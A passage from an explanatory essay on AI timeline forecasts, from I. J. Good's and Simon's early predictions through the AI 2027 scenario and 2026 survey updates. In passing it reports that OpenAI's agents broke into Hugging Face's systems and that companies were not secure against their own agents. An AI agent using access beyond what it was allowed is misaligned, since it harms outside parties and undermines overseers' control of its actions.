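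The second target has also become less clear. In mid-2026 Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy, and noted that it was unclear whether the reasons were technical or social. In September OpenAI again spoke of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but described it as working under human supervision. OpenAI has kept the date but varied its description of what will happen by then. It would help anyone who wants to grade the target in 2028 to write down now what would count as meeting it.

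A miss would be hard to interpret because OpenAI might slow down on purpose. It paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and it says it will slow or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes the whole industry slows down. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI may have found the problem too hard, or it may have heeded its own warnings and waited.

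### Planning across many dates

People choosing a career or a policy must decide before they know how such targets turn out. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends that they plan with "broad timelines", which spread probability widely over possible dates. He argues that informed people disagree so much that anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He loosely defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if their aims were bad and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

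Even forecasters known for early dates spread their probabilities over many years. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord divides the same distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later terms. By these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in nearly two cases out of three.

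Ord warns officials not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date suits them, or to wait until the experts agree. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't reasonably plan as if it won't. But Ord thinks people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a field of research. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value.

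One of Ord's readers replied that most people should concentrate on early dates anyway. The reader argued that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have prepared for it and the danger will be greater, so each person's work will count for more. The reader also thought early arrival more likely than Ord did, and gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years.

Suppose someone is choosing between an urgent project and a book. The project is worth 10 units if transformative AI arrives within five years and 1 unit if it comes later, while the book is worth nothing in the first case and 5 units in the second. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected values are 2.8 for the project and 4 for the book, and with a 50% chance they are 5.5 and 2.5. The project becomes the better choice when the chance of early arrival exceeds about 29%. A forecast that raised the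 person's estimate from 20% to 27% would therefore be evidence about timing, but the book would still be the better choice.

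## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to the 2010s

AI researchers began predicting dates for human-level AI in the 1950s, when the field was new. Those dates passed, and many people now believe that AI researchers have always said "twenty years" and always will. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this reputation for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that some of the founders were far too optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but that several of the best-known quotations make them look worse than they were.

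### I. J. Good's dates

The British mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good is a useful forecaster to follow because he gave estimates four times in eleven years.

| Year | What Good predicted | Time from the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in about 20 years, if anyone builds one within a century | 20 years |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science, in 1978 | 16 years |
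| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not, by the end of the century | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 24 years |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. That is more than human-level AI, but Good thought the extra step would be short. In 1962 he argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Isaac Newton only slightly more again. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one.

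Good's 1959 prediction was more cautious than "twenty years" suggests. He allowed for an error of a factor of one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. He also made the estimate conditional on success within a hundred years, which he considered "odds on". If he meant a 60% chance of success within the century, with half of that chance falling before 1979, the chance of success by 1979 was only 30%. By 1962 his date had hardly changed, but his cost estimate had risen from $100 million to about $500 million.

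The 1965 statement is consistent with both 1978 and 1994, so Good may not have changed his mind by then. By 1970, though, he had moved his date from 1978 to 1994, a shift of sixteen years in only eight. Laplace's rule would have moved it just as fast. Good made this revision while 1978 was still eight years away, so it was not strictly a deferral. Unlike William Miller, he revised a date that had begun to look too early instead of waiting until he had missed it. No ultraintelligent machine had been built by 2004, when his new range ended. Muehlhauser quotes no probability for that range, so it is hard to say how badly Good missed.

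Good also had a motive for naming early dates. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which contains the 1965 prediction, begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also expected it to be the last invention that people would need to make. These beliefs gave him reason to hope for a near date, and that hope may have shortened his estimates. Even so, five years afterwards he gave a later date.

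### What Simon and Minsky said

Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, made some predictions that were plainly wrong. In 1957 he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. Early researchers cared so much about chess because many of them believed that understanding how to play it at the highest level would mean understanding the core of human thought.

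Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that the sentence comes from a discussion of which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon expected people to keep an advantage over machines in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

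Simon was relying on the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which people specialize in whatever they do relatively best. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still pay him to type, because her time is worth more in court. In the same way, people could still have plenty of work even if machines could do every job. The context shows that Simon did not expect people to be idle by 1980, but his claim about what machines could do was still almost as sweeping as it sounds, and it was false.

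A 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach gave an even nearer date, quoting the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser did not find a copy. Other evidence counts against Darrach. He wrote that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

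Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who often said that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or of Minsky agreeing before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. In a 1967 book, he wrote that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, which means by 1997 if a generation is thirty years. The *Life* quotation should not count against him, but his 1967 prediction was still much too optimistic.

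### Colleagues who expected a longer wait

Simon and Minsky did not persuade everyone even at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, gave a sceptical picture of computers that McCarthy told him was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

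Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that recognizing patterns or translating languages well might require a new type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed attack on the methods of AI research in 1965. Muehlhauser expected to find it poor but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he acknowledges that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had turned out. He guesses that a newcomer who had spent less than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists, could easily have believed them, but that one who had spent more than 40 hours would probably have agreed with Shannon.

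Most early papers on AI did not predict when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers who published no prediction may have had doubts that they saw no reason to publish. In the only survey from the period, 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field gave their views in 1972 on when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level.

| Time until human-level AI | Share of respondents | Dates covered |
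|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. More than half of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, but only about a quarter of them gave a short timeline like those in Simon's and Minsky's famous predictions. The survey is weaker evidence about the 1960s, because some of the early enthusiasm may have worn off by 1972. It also didn't ask the scientists how sure they were.

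After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within decades. Muehlhauser attributes this partly to embarrassment about the earlier predictions. Investors became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of the boom, to warn of what would happen if expectations rose too high. A later search of the literature found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. This record doesn't fit the popular idea that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade since the 1950s.

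### Ninety-five predictions on one graph

A fair test needs a large collection of predictions, because a few bad ones are easy to find. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered the predictions from the literature. Of the 257, 95 were predictions of when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive.

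The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong converted each one into a single year by a set of rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If a source reported several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster spoke only of AI somewhat below or above the human level, he took the date as it stood.

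These rules required some guesswork. Armstrong had to decide, for instance, whether "during this century" gave a range or a final date. Good's 1965 prediction, "within the twentieth century", implies a wait of 17 years if it is read as a range with a midpoint of 1982, but 35 years if it is read as a final date. Only the first reading supports the claim that forecasters always say about twenty years. The conversion also treats a median, a firm date and a loose hope as the same kind of statement.

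The predictions differed widely, some by fifty years, as Armstrong and Sotala had expected. Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the arrival of AI has either advantage. Some forecasters relied only on a feeling, and the paper gives Good in 1962 and Armstrong himself in 2007 as examples. Others argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in some respect, such as operations per second. That follows only if no new insight is needed once the hardware exists, and many of them never argued for this.

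Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular claims about such predictions. One is the Maes–Garreau law, which says that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years either side of the expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over fifty years, a ten-year window would contain 20% by chance, so the law has little support.

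The other claim, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, is better supported. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. This was the most common range, but "always" is a large exaggeration. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern among experts weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

They drew a harsher conclusion from two comparisons. Experts and non-experts seemed to place human-level AI almost the same number of years away, and so did the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is weak evidence, and not only because there were so few of them. A graph of the number of years predicted can't distinguish a carefully reasoned forecast of twenty years from a careless one. Recent forecasts also had not had time to fail by 2012, since a twenty-year prediction made in 2005 would not come due until 2025. The comparison between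 experts and non-experts had a more basic fault.

### A misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, reported that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One of the eight columns that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction was headed "expert authority". It marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that this was how the error had happened, and both men accepted that the finding was wrong.

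"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave a reason could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Good, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Their predictions in one group were likely to resemble their predictions in the other.

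Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions based on expert authority looked much like other predictions. That doesn't show whether AI researchers know more than other people about when AI will arrive. Armstrong later sorted the forecasters by occupation, distinguishing AGI researchers, who work directly on general AI, from other AI researchers, who mostly work on narrower problems.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
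|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years away. They may have understood the problem better, but people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose it as a career. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", though he saw a tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. The reputation for always predicting human-level AI in twenty years fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than it fits AI researchers in general.

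*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the research organization RAND, still cites the finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, without mentioning the error or its correction.

### How much the collection can show

Even without the error, the collection is a poor sample of what informed people thought. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from it and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were by a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, but this must be a slip for 19 if the total is 65.)

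Kruel's interviewees were varied and included a leading mathematician and a historian. The 1990s futurists, however, read and answered one another, so their 18 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 18 independent opinions. The search may also have favoured people the searchers already knew. The Singularity Institute, which commissioned the search, had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the institute's founders belonged to the futurists' circle. Muehlhauser suspects that people with friends in mainstream AI research would have collected quite different forecasts.

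Published forecasts can also be biased because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to publish a date. A prediction that it will arrive in 15 years is news, while a researcher who expects it in 150 may never mention it. In the 1972 survey, 27% of respondents expected it within twenty years. If they had been three times as likely as their colleagues to publish a date, just over half of the published dates would have been within twenty years, almost twice the actual share of respondents who expected it by then.

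AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this effect makes public predictions too early by less than ten years on average. It also estimates that predictions from the most optimistic groups are around twenty years too early because optimists are more likely to enter the field. Both figures are guesses, but they give readers a rough idea of how much later than a typical published date their own estimate should be.

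Forecasters also disagree partly because they were predicting different things. When Kruel asked about machines roughly as good as humans, the AI researcher Pei Wang took him to mean machines that process information on the same principles as people, even if they behave differently. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, answered a question about when machines could do around 80% of human jobs. The two milestones could be reached decades apart.

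The record therefore supports some distrust of any single date. Forecasts that differ by as much as a century can't all be nearly right, and older predictions are about as spread out as newer ones, which is a weak sign that forecasters weren't learning much from events. But earlier forecasts of twenty years don't prove that a new one is worthless, because the forecast distance would also stay the same if the event had a known, constant chance of happening each year. AI Impacts likewise sees weak evidence that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years away, but little evidence that a bias causes this preference.

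### Whether the two-decade pattern has ended

The RAND review describes a persistent tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction is made, and leaves open whether recent forecasts depart from this pattern. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 24 years away and so still fits the pattern. But on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median for AGI fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten in 2025.

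The review traces the pattern of "about twenty years" predictions to early surveys of experts. This is doubtful, because Armstrong and Sotala found the pattern mainly in statements that people chose to make in public, and the median answer in the 1972 survey was about twice as far away. The 2023 figure is also less typical than it looks, because a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, 38 years away. Researchers' median prediction had moved into the twenty-year range from well outside it.

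The old joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away no longer describes either series. The predicted wait shrank by 14 years in one year in the surveys and by more than 40 years in five years on Metaculus. With a fixed date it would have shrunk by only one year per year, so the forecasters must have changed their minds. They may have learned from the progress of AI systems or followed a change of mood. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, which probably explains part of the gap between its date and the researchers'.

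## AI forecasts of the 2020s checked against events

Most predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can yet tell whether the forecasters who brought theirs forward after 2020 were right to do so. But many of the same people also predicted how well AI would do on a particular test, or how much AI companies would earn, by the end of a given year. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. On the whole, independent forecasters expected these milestones too late, while the heads of AI companies expected them too early.

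### Milestones that arrived early

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared what several groups expected of AI with what happened over 18 months. He took many of the forecasts from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025. The panel includes superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records on geopolitical questions. Epoch AI supplied the revenue figures and the scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The testing organization METR supplied the "80% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

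| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
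| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, but still higher than most. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

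The five rows are less independent than they look. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that Epoch AI had measured since 2024 would last, and Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts all underestimated progress. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

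The biggest surprise was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though it may take years to confirm the proof.

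Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked a survey from around the end of 2024. The median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (forecast 60%, result 72.6%), and on the hacking test Cybench (forecast 62%, result 82%). They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, for which AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a forecast of 88% and a result of 81%. Months later, most LEAP members still expected less than 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. "Almost everyone" therefore describes LEAP members better than this survey's respondents.

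In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) singles out Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both come from the community that has long worried about AI risk. Their forecasts for 2025 were very accurate, and they erred mainly by underestimating how much AI companies would earn. Matthews had dismissed that community's fears in 2015 and now trusts its forecasts much more. But he chose these examples knowing how they had turned out, and he works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has supported work on AI risk for years. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong.

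Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none, even though the FrontierMath score was more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. Test scores that arrive ahead of forecast are therefore at most indirect evidence that transformative AI is close.

### Musk's and Amodei's dates

In April 2024, Musk forecast AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. His error was much larger than the leaders' average. In the same interview he also gave the timing as "next year, within two years", which extended the deadline to April 2026. That date has also passed, and he has since named later ones.

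In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. This forecast is harder to grade because he did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. For the software industry as a whole, it was a clear miss. A few weeks after the forecast, Google said that AI produced well over 30% of its new code, and nobody has shown that the industry came anywhere near 90% by September 2025.

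Under Todd's rule of thumb, Amodei's six months could stretch to 18, a period that ended in September 2026. Musk's 21 months could stretch to 63, a period that won't end until mid-2029. His miss doesn't yet contradict the rule, but only because the rule allows long forecasts so much extra time.

Anthropic also predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. Redwood gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more precise one, with intermediate steps that people could check beforehand. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, did include such steps. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions:

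- Three were on track.
- One was clearly wrong, that openly available models would fade.
- Two were open.
- Two were too early to grade.

He also expected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, but Matthews reports that the total is on track to reach $650 to $700 billion. These results do not yet show whether AGI will arrive in 2027.

### What *AI 2027* predicted and how its authors graded it

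Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario with the most checkable detail, *AI 2027*, on April 3, 2025. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027, uses the resulting systems to speed up its own research, and by the end of that year reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people at nearly all mental work.

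Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, presented its scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that quick. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo already had a median of 2028. But Kokotajlo spoke much more firmly to the *New York Times*. In The Star's reprint, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he predicts AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". It is therefore somewhat understandable that newspapers later treated 2027 as his point date.

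In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had produced the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. For each measure, it estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
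- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times if one uses the graph that the team originally published, which contained an error.

The overall pace came to about 65%, though the figure depends on the averaging method. The team averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power and it did not want that subject to dominate. Without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule, although some were easy. For example, one described how companies already trained their models when the scenario appeared.

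The team then used the pace to correct the dates. In the scenario, 2027 begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those points would come 32 and 51 months after publication, so the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before.

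In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the grading upwards in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, putting the pace at 70% to 90%. They admitted that some of the predictions for mid-2026 had failed. In the scenario, the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects by then, but there was no sign of this in reality. OpenBrain was also secure against criminal groups and disloyal staff in the scenario, while the real companies were not yet secure against their own AI agents. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

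A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the earlier figure of 65% mostly reflected test results and the building of data centres. By the team's own estimate, the speed-up that AI was giving to AI research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A co-author of the scenario replied that revenue had since moved ahead of the prediction. Revenue shows that people find the systems useful, but the scenario's date depends on faster research turning an AI that programs well into a superintelligence within months. The forecast can therefore score well on most of its details and still be wrong about the cause that determines its date.

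New evidence about that cause came in November 2026, when METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then.

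If METR is right, the measure that had lagged furthest behind is now ahead. But the estimate covers only one company and relies on an index that combines many tests, and some of the scores come from unreleased models. The blogger Zvi also notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed some findings from the published version, including the analysis of what might hold progress back.

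Data from ordinary work show slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply, and the gap was widening. Naam suggests that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam's figures and METR's describe different companies and may both be correct.

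### Coders, researchers and AGI

Reports about these forecasts often confuse one milestone with another. The AI Futures Project distinguishes at least three before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo gives quite different dates for each.

| Milestone | Definition | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Late 2029 (in January 2026), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) |
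| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | About the end of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November) |
| AGI | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all mental work | 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026) |

The August date is for an automated coder and the January date is for AGI, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that Kokotajlo had brought his forecast forward by three years. AI Futures Project also complains that several newspapers attributed results to Kokotajlo that were based on Lifland's assumptions, which the project's website used by default.

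Their medians for AGI go back several years and have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In December 2022 Kokotajlo expected to wait a little under five years. He kept his date at 2027 until it was about two and a half years away, then moved it later, partly because the gains from training ever larger models seemed to be slowing. In January 2026 he again expected to wait five years, but he had not been saying "five years" all along. Lifland used to assume that people in AI are biased towards early dates. His median moved from 2060 to 2031 as AI did better on tests than he expected, then to 2033 in July 2025 after the team corrected several mistakes that an outside critic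 had found in its model.

The forecast dates for automated coding moved earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new doubling times rest largely on measurements, but the lower requirement is a judgement, and it also moved his date earlier.

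In August the team added two more ways of forecasting an automated coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave about the same date and became somewhat more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the team may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The forecasters still disagreed, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would not arrive before October 2070.

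After METR's report, the whole team forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for this milestone had been about 2030. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028. Its forecasts have moved both earlier and later, so they show less sign of predictable drift than a series of deferrals would. The revisions are also large for people who follow the evidence so closely. Zvi thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not and that some people are overreacting. He asks why forecasters needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. One answer is that an outsider with access to a company is less likely to exaggerate than its staff.

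The new forecasts will be harder to grade than the old ones. Since August 2026, the team has forecast what will happen if companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. Before that, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, a grader will have to decide whether the forecast was wrong or the companies held back. The team is calling for a pause, so it hopes companies will not develop AI that fast.

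### How surveys and platforms moved

Larger groups of forecasters have also moved towards earlier dates, but each group answered a different question.

| Source | What it asks about | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
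| Metaculus | AI passes a set of tests, some of them with robots | About 50 years away (in 2020) | About 5 years away (in 2025) |
| LEAP | AI beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | No earlier figure | 2050 (in 2026) |

In the same year, two questions in the AI Impacts survey produced medians 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt the machines. But respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every job. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the wording. According to the review, rephrasing the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. A difference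 of that size between two groups may therefore be weak evidence that their beliefs differ.

Metaculus's forecast moved furthest, and its definition of AGI is the easiest to check. One version of its question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, among other tests. Its less demanding definition helps explain why its users expect AGI in the early 2030s while LEAP's median is 2050. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups in LEAP also raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that most of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The experts also disagreed widely, and differences between them accounted for about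 half of the total variation in their answers.

The RAND review argues that the case for earlier dates is stronger when forecasts from several methods move in the same direction. Such agreement strengthens the case only to the extent that the methods draw on separate evidence, and survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all watched the same AI systems improve. The review also warns that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to measure anyone's calibration.

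In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall, neither too hopeful nor too cautious. By then AI could write a high school essay but not fold laundry. The forecasts about mathematics that researchers gave in December 2024 seem to have been decades too late, so a group's good record in one period may not last into the next.

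### Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AGI is close, whatever the milestones show. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he compares two statements by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2026 Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. A few months later he expected it in "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus accepts the January estimate and thinks the newer one is wrong.

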